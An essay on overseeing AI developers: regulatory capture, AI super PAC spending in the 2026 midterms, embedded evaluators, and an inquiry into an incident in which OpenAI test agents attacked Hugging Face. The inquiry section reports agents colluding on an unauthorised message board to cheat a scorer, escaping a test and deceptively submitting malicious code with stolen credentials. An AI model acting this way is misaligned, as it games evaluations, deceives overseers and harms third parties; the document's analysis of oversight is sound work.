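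Better information also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI software to detect fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist. But because the department had no clear procedure for handling the warnings, it followed up late and inconsistently, so better detection did not improve its ability to compel.

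80,000 Hours proposes giving Congress and auditors access to the most capable AI systems, including any too dangerous to release widely. This would help most if the systems came from different developers. If every overseer used a model from the company under investigation, a bias in that model could mislead them all. Hadshar also warned Qureshi that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent their leaders from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

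### Would a monopolist restrain itself?

Even if nobody could resist the holder of such power, it might have a selfish reason to treat people tolerably. The economist Henry Thompson (not the theorist of institutional corruption) models this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His monopolist is an AI system far more capable than people and indifferent to their welfare. It wants zinc, which people produce, and nobody can punish or escape it.

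The AI can seize all the zinc this year, worth S. People then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only a small amount, s, in each later year. Alternatively, it can take a moderate amount, T, every year and leave people enough to keep working. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values zinc next year compared with zinc today. Taking a moderate amount for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore restrains itself if

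δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, it does so when δ is at least two-thirds. Henry Thompson expects such a system to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. His reasoning comes from Mancur Olson's later work on autocrats, which argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on everyone's output has an "encompassing interest" in keeping it high.

In other versions of the model, people have more ways to protect themselves. If they can move to a rival AI's territory, their current AI takes less to keep them. If the AI has only one chance to steal, people can produce just enough to live on, and it may then pay them in advance to make more. In each case, people are safer because they can withhold something the AI wants.

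The model therefore depends on people's work being worth taxing, and according to the argument from replaceable cooperation, it wouldn't be. Henry Thompson replies with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power and leave the mining to them. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living. Suppose miners produce 100 units on a piece of land and need 60 to survive, which leaves 40 for the AI. If machines on the same land produce 100 and need 20 to run, the AI gets 80 by replacing the miners, and its encompassing interest is then in the machines.

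The model is more convincing if AI has replaced some workers than if it has replaced nearly all of them. It might also apply to a company or government that controlled the AI, though its human leaders may be less patient or may care about people for other reasons.

### A restrained master still dominates

Republican philosophers would object to the monopolist even if taxes stayed low forever, because people would be safe only while their safety was profitable. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies Pettit's theory of non-domination to AI. Under that theory, the monopolist is like a kind master who still dominates his slave. Henry Thompson accepts that his own reasoning would apply equally well to a "rational slave-owner".

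Hamilton thinks algorithms already dominate people in a milder way. He imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because otherwise advertisements for rings might appear on the couple's other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't hold to account. This is a weak case of domination because the private window gives him a small protection. A person whose only source of income depended on such a system would have no similar protection.

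AI could also reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and does not get hungry or proud. A program that inspected the foundry would have no brother-in-law there to favor. But they add that citizens need equal influence over the people behind an algorithm, such as the managers of a bank that uses one to decide on loans. Otherwise the algorithm may just carry out its makers' wishes. Their argument is persuasive about replacing a biased clerk with an algorithm, but it gives no reason to relax oversight of the people who choose the algorithm.

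80,000 Hours accepts that most people might live better under such concentrated power than the richest people do today, so someone who cares mainly about living standards may not much mind a ruler who shows restraint. But that person would still want some assurance that the good treatment would last, and a ruler whom nobody can remove has little reason to give any.

### Can people hold to account what they can't understand?

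Overseers may fail even if they keep all their formal powers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He thinks nobody had reason to state this assumption because it had always been true. He tests it on a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than any human institution. A constitution puts the system in charge of a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.

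Rost compares this system with a central bank. Few citizens can follow a central bank's reasoning, but legislators with their own economists can question its governors, check whether it has met its inflation target, and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. The imaginary AI's overseers could not follow its reasoning, judge its explanations, or be sure that it could not evade their penalties. All three checks would fail for the same reason, as can happen with three auditors who share a funder.

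He distinguishes a system whose reasoning is hidden from one whose reasoning people could not follow even with full access. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes. It is a simple statistical model, and the only obstacle to outside inspection was its developer's claim of trade secrecy. A disclosure rule could solve that problem, but it would not help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding.

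However, people often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Aristotle thought the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder, and an engineer who can't design a chimney filter can still measure the smoke. Rost accepts that overseers can rely on an AI's track record when it is moderately more capable than they are. He doubts this works when the gap is very large, because the AI could influence the measures they use to judge it and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. His argument is therefore strongest for decisions whose results are slow to appear or hard to attribute, and much weaker where a simple measurement is enough to judge the result.

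Critics may also say that Rost has chosen standards that the AI was bound to fail. He takes them from democratic and republican theory, which already requires rulers to give reasons that citizens can understand. He replies that the same standards produce mixed verdicts on existing institutions, since central banks largely meet the standard for accountability while COMPAS partly fails the one for legitimacy. That shows only that institutions run by people can meet the standards. A critic who judges governments purely by their results will still think that Rost's choice of standards guaranteed his conclusion.

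Rost mainly considers an AI that governs. Overseeing AI developers is different because their executives have ordinary human minds, and a regulator can understand their plans, contracts and deadlines. The FAA failed to understand MCAS mainly because Boeing withheld information, including a simulator test that any pilot could have interpreted. But Rost thinks his argument also applies wherever AI systems outgrow their overseers faster than people can develop tools to interpret them. A duty to disclose would have given the FAA the simulator result, but it would help much less if a developer's own engineers could not explain why their model had done something.

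## How AI developers influence the officials who oversee them

Officials who oversee AI developers often have to ask those developers how the technology works. Dickinson argues that policymakers know how little they understand and turn to experts, many of whom work for large technology companies with a stake in the answer. Developers also employ lobbyists and hire former officials. In 2026, some of their executives and investors also became major donors in congressional elections.

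### Who explains AI to the government

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants but also says that 21 people testified, so industry's share was between about half and five-eighths. She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies should lead it.

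Her best example concerns the benefits of AI. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification.

Leach has weaker evidence that senators learned from industry to see AI as unstoppable. She quotes William Dally, an executive at the chip company Nvidia, saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony. The senators also heard testimony from critics, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in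 training the most powerful systems.

Written comments on federal AI policy suggest that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical literature. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

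Citation counts can miss a lot, though. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may have no way to check them. Companies may also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues don't know how the comments affected regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

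The study also found that 38 organisations, about 5 percent of those it examined, made 55 percent of all self-citations. They included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. An agency that wants independent evidence therefore has to check who produced each source, no matter who submitted it.

### What insiders and news reports describe

Much influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who might have seen it. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

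Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said AI developers influence officials through agenda-setting, such as persuading them that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race". Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details of a model's training data, in 9. They named donations and gifts in only 4.

Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Few worried about rules that shut out new competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. One said such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer disagreed and suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because compliance would then cost them little and their competitors would have to catch up.

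Despite these worries, most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. These are informed opinions, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. Excluding people who worked for developers avoided an obvious bias but also excluded those who knew most about the companies' intentions.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and searched 100 news articles for them. Researchers had shared 25 of these articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

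The result depended heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers chose but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which defies an overseer rather than influencing one.

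Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied this conduct. The most common, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. But people can make that argument sincerely, and it is sometimes true.

Neither study can show that a developer's influence changed a particular decision. Wei and colleagues collected opinions, and Birhane and colleagues say their results don't reveal any effect on what regulators did. Both studies are more useful for deciding where to look for capture than for measuring how much there is.

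### Lobbyists and former officials

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry. These figures show who took part early in the debate, but they don't measure what anyone gained from it.

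According to one expert, elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub, and governments often defer to what they take to be an industry consensus. Trade associations can create the impression of consensus, and the largest companies may have the most control over what an association says. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

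Some lobbyists used to work for the officials they now lobby. One expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

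Birhane and colleagues found ten moves between government and industry in their articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official owned a stake in a company while in office, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a job they might get later. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024, but some expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce and companies wanted to hire the people who wrote them.

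Some companies also help fund government posts for technical staff, which public budgets often don't cover. The former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise made offices somewhat less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could reflect the sponsor's influence or a better understanding of the technology.

### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In 2024, one of the experts pointed to an announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. Two years later its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were among the largest donors to a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums, including from companies, and spend them on elections. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

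Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws on AI, started in August 2025. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are among its main donors. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

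After the November elections, NDTV Profit published these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The figures in the table add up to at least $117 million. Other published totals are lower because they cover less. Sledge, using federal records in late October, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, cites a total of $79 million spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. The table's figures probably also include some spending on state elections and transfers to other groups. For example, Leading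 the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in California.

That may not explain the whole gap. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.4 million, and Stan reports about $10 million for the general election. The sum is about $37 million, $17 million less than the total in the table.

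Some of the money is also hard to trace. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run political issue ads without naming its donors, and that groups seeking tougher rules have a transparency problem of their own. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an analysis in The Intercept that found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

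These donors also spent money outside the two networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Stan puts their gifts to Leading the Future at $25 million each, so more than half of their money went elsewhere, though they also have business interests outside AI.

### What the money achieved

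The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to someone who shared Leading the Future's views.

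Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" other legislators out of regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If this worked, it would be hard to detect, because a bill that a legislator is too afraid to propose leaves no record. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

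Leading the Future also lost donor support over its campaign against Bores. Brockman cancelled a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, most of whom would probably have won anyway, so its record of 41 wins out of 48 is poor evidence of influence.

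Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive general-election race. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres, the large buildings that house AI companies' computers, helped decide important races as Democrats took control of Congress. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

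The effect of this anger is hard to separate from that of a bad year for Republicans. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, the Republicans Public First supported should have done noticeably better than the other network's. But this is a weak test, because there were only a handful of close races.

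Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Still, NDTV Profit points out that access to legislators can help a group block or weaken a bill, which takes far fewer allies than passing one. A bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

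### Rivals with the same source of money

The political networks Public First and Leading the Future backed opposite sides in the Bores race, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that the AI industry will dictate its own rules. Sceptics about money in politics have long argued that companies spend much of their political money fighting one another. A legislator who wants to regulate AI now knows that one network may attack her but another may defend her, which gives her more protection than someone who opposed Standard Oil had in 1890.

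But both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Like the two chambers that worried the Federal Farmer, they may argue about how strictly to regulate AI systems, but neither has much reason to support someone who wants far fewer built. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. It spent over $1 million against each of two candidates who lost, but the two networks spent far more.

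Public First also helps choose the people who will oversee its donors. One of its main beneficiaries was Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping her defeat a progressive primary challenger. She has promised to regulate chatbots and demand more accountability, and nothing suggests that she does what Anthropic wants. Lessig would still worry about an overseer who relied on money from people connected to a company she oversees.

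Anthropic could also gain from strict rules if it already met them and its competitors did not. Or its leaders may believe that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Either motive would lead to the same donations, so the motive can't be inferred from them. Whether Anthropic supported a rule that cost it much more than its competitors would be better evidence.

The rivalry probably protects the public on questions where the networks disagree, such as whether federal law should override state laws, but it does little where they agree. On those questions, the main check in 2026 was voters, who rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

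### When the government presses developers

Governments can pressure developers too. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

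The department can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a democracy's army fights, and that any customer can refuse terms it dislikes. But the label went beyond ending a contract, because it could also drive away Anthropic's other customers. Other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused a similar demand.

In this dispute, a government tried to remove limits that a company had placed on the government's use of its product, which is nearly the reverse of capture. An official who wants unrestricted access to an AI system may also be a poor judge of whether it is safe. Hadshar's warning that government control of AI companies could help officials seize power applies to cases like this.

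Pressure from officials also makes political donations harder to interpret. NDTV Profit mentions the vast sums technology billionaires have spent to win favour with President Trump. A donor may want a favour or, as McChesney's theory of political extortion would suggest, may want to avoid the kind of treatment Anthropic received. After the Democrats' victory, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas Congress would print. Subpoenas are an ordinary tool of oversight, but they would look more like extortion if investigations regularly ended after companies donated.

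### Do these cases amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a defensible account of the public interest, which is hard to give for AI. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm.

The claim that Leading the Future has captured Congress fails the next part of the test, which is to show that policy moved towards the industry's interest. The network's intentions and much of its spending are public, but nobody has identified a decision that it changed. The lack of a comprehensive federal AI law doesn't prove capture, because disagreement between the parties and the Senate's 60-vote rule could explain it without donations. A vote in Congress on overriding state AI laws would be a better test, because researchers could check whether members the network had supported changed their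 positions, and compare them with similar members who had received nothing.

The claim that senators absorbed the industry's view of AI has a different weakness. Leach shows that senators often agreed with industry witnesses, but not that the witnesses changed the senators' minds or that their agreement led to a decision.

The strongest case comes from Europe, where accounts describe a change in policy, the companies that wanted it, and what they did to get it. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concludes that years of pressure from technology companies weakened safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their AI products. Birhane and colleagues also cite critics who say that a European code of practice, which industry helped to write, became weaker over successive drafts until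 protections for human rights were optional.

Even in this case, the evidence makes what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture plausible but doesn't yet prove it. European governments had their own reasons to relax the rules, since some hoped to attract technology companies. People also disagree about whether the original rules were better for the public.

Institutional corruption in Thompson's sense is easier to establish, because it doesn't require showing that a decision changed. Some of the legislators who will write American AI law won their seats with help from networks that AI executives and investors fund. Thompson would have reason to worry about that help even before those legislators vote.

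## What each view implies for overseeing AI developers

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so much of the outside oversight of American AI developers came from organisations the developers had invited in. These organisations became more important after July, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators much the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

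### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research, which does such testing, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test just before release comes too late. A model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo gains work if developers accept this argument. However, the Hugging Face attack supports it, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

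Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and will publish its results. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the six-person team can't see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance.

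Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

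OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

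OpenAI keeps substantial control under Apollo's terms. It selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but not just because the material looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

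Sydney Von Arx, founder of another AI safety group, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

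### The accord, the laws and the companies' own boards

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to read the reports and make sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government auditor or common testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves.

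Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

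Public authorities have powers that these auditors lack, although lawsuits usually come after the harm. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to compel testimony and documents in its investigation of AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

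Two newer laws require developers to disclose information earlier. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

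Two Californian bills dealt with the evaluators. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish | Who can compel |
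|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer for Accenture; METR takes no payment for independent assessments | The developer | The evaluator, subject to redaction and sometimes approval | Nobody outside the company |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | The accord requires reports only to the board | The developer's board |
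| New York's RAISE Act | The state | The state | The developer, beyond what the law makes it report | The developer must publish its safety plan | The attorney general, through the courts |
| European Commission | The Commission | Public funds | The Commission can demand it | The Commission, within rules on trade secrets | The Commission, through orders and fines |

The companies also have internal overseers with formal power. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, the kind of separation the Federal Farmer mocked as a partition in a building. The foundation's wealth also consists largely of its stake in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees hold no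 shares in the company. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack in August, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

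Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, also describes the inquiry's limits in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the team could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how well OpenAI had investigated it. Almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July.

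The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. With little time, the team relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to read the transcripts. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*), readers noticed a footnote about one of GPT-5.6's mistakes. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. One version of GPT-5.6 had also taken part in the attack, but accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

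One commenter went further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that nobody should call the report independent. METR took no payment, and the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. METR also says in its opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The commenter's other point, that future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, is better supported.

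Bovens's three tasks help show where the weakness lies. The investigators observed a good deal, but only within a window that OpenAI had chosen. They could judge the agents but not the company, and they could not compel anyone. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But CrowdStrike and METR both depended on OpenAI for access, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two investigators with their own sources.

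### Where each account expects failure

Suppose a developer chooses an evaluator, pays it and decides what it may see, much as Anthropic does with Accenture. Machiavelli would start with what the evaluator's staff might come to owe the developer. They get early access to important models, which helps their reputations, and some may hope the developer will hire them.

Several existing rules would limit such favours. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares, and OpenAI has protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would break that rule. Goodfire is a less obvious case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is evidence of independence,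 but the price shows how much a developer might one day offer an evaluator it likes.

Machiavelli also wanted ordinary people to be able to accuse the powerful. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less when employees think talking to them is risky. A law could protect a channel for employees to report to evaluators while still punishing anyone who leaks trade secrets to a competitor.

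Even an evaluator that accepts no favours depends on the developer to renew its contract. On the dependence view, the remedy is a fund that all developers pay into and an outside body that assigns evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat reform. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that can choose may hire that one every time, but random assignment would select it only about one time in five. The other four would also stop losing work for being strict. The pool is small, though, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

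Pooled funding would do little for METR, which no longer depends on developers for fees but still depends on them for access. The companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator in that position would benefit more from a legal right to enter the company and see documents than from a new source of money.

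Constitutional writers would want several overseers, and OpenAI has four. But each examines a different subject, so the others may not notice its mistakes. All four also need OpenAI's permission for access. As the shared-funder calculation showed, adding overseers hardly helps when the same party can influence them all. Two evaluators with overlapping tasks, one admitted by the developer and one appointed by a government, would probably be safer than four who all need the developer's permission.

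In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend the constitutional approach by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They want each actor to face checks from the others at several levels of government. This approach suits cases in which AI agents act against their developer's wishes. But a company may also escape blame for failing to control its agents by saying they acted alone, so the law would still need to hold the developer responsible.

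Capture theorists would ask how much the developer gains from an evaluator's silence. Suppose a critical report would delay a model and cost its developer $400 million, and each dollar the developer spends on influence is worth one cent to the evaluator. The developer could then offer benefits worth up to $4 million to the evaluator. If the evaluator has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $10 million in future work, its expected penalty is only $2 million. A $2 million reward for proving a serious problem would make honesty as profitable as silence.

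Large rewards would also tempt evaluators to exaggerate, so somebody else would have to verify their findings. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy, making the secret less valuable, may work better here. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If the developer could not proceed until an evaluator had verified the claims, withholding a document would hurt the developer by leaving a claim unproven. This requirement would also delay some safe models.

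Stigler might suspect the auditors too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in the business that such rules would regulate, and strict accreditation could shut out small nonprofits. The worry about undercutting is still reasonable, because in Gujarat some auditors charged far less than a proper audit cost.

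Writers on oligarchy would object that all these remedies depend on rules that developers can influence, through political spending or by writing the standards. They would give citizens a body with its own powers, such as a panel chosen by lot with a budget, technical staff and the right to order a public hearing or the release of a redacted passage. Its members could not inspect a model's training, but they could judge whether "trade secret" was a plausible reason to hide a safety failure. Developers would have less to offer panel members who served only once, though they might still mislead the panel or persuade a legislature to abolish it.

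| Remedy | What it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on shares, side business and later jobs | Gratitude and hope of reward | The need for access |
| Pooled funding and random assignment | Fear of losing the contract | The developer's control of information |
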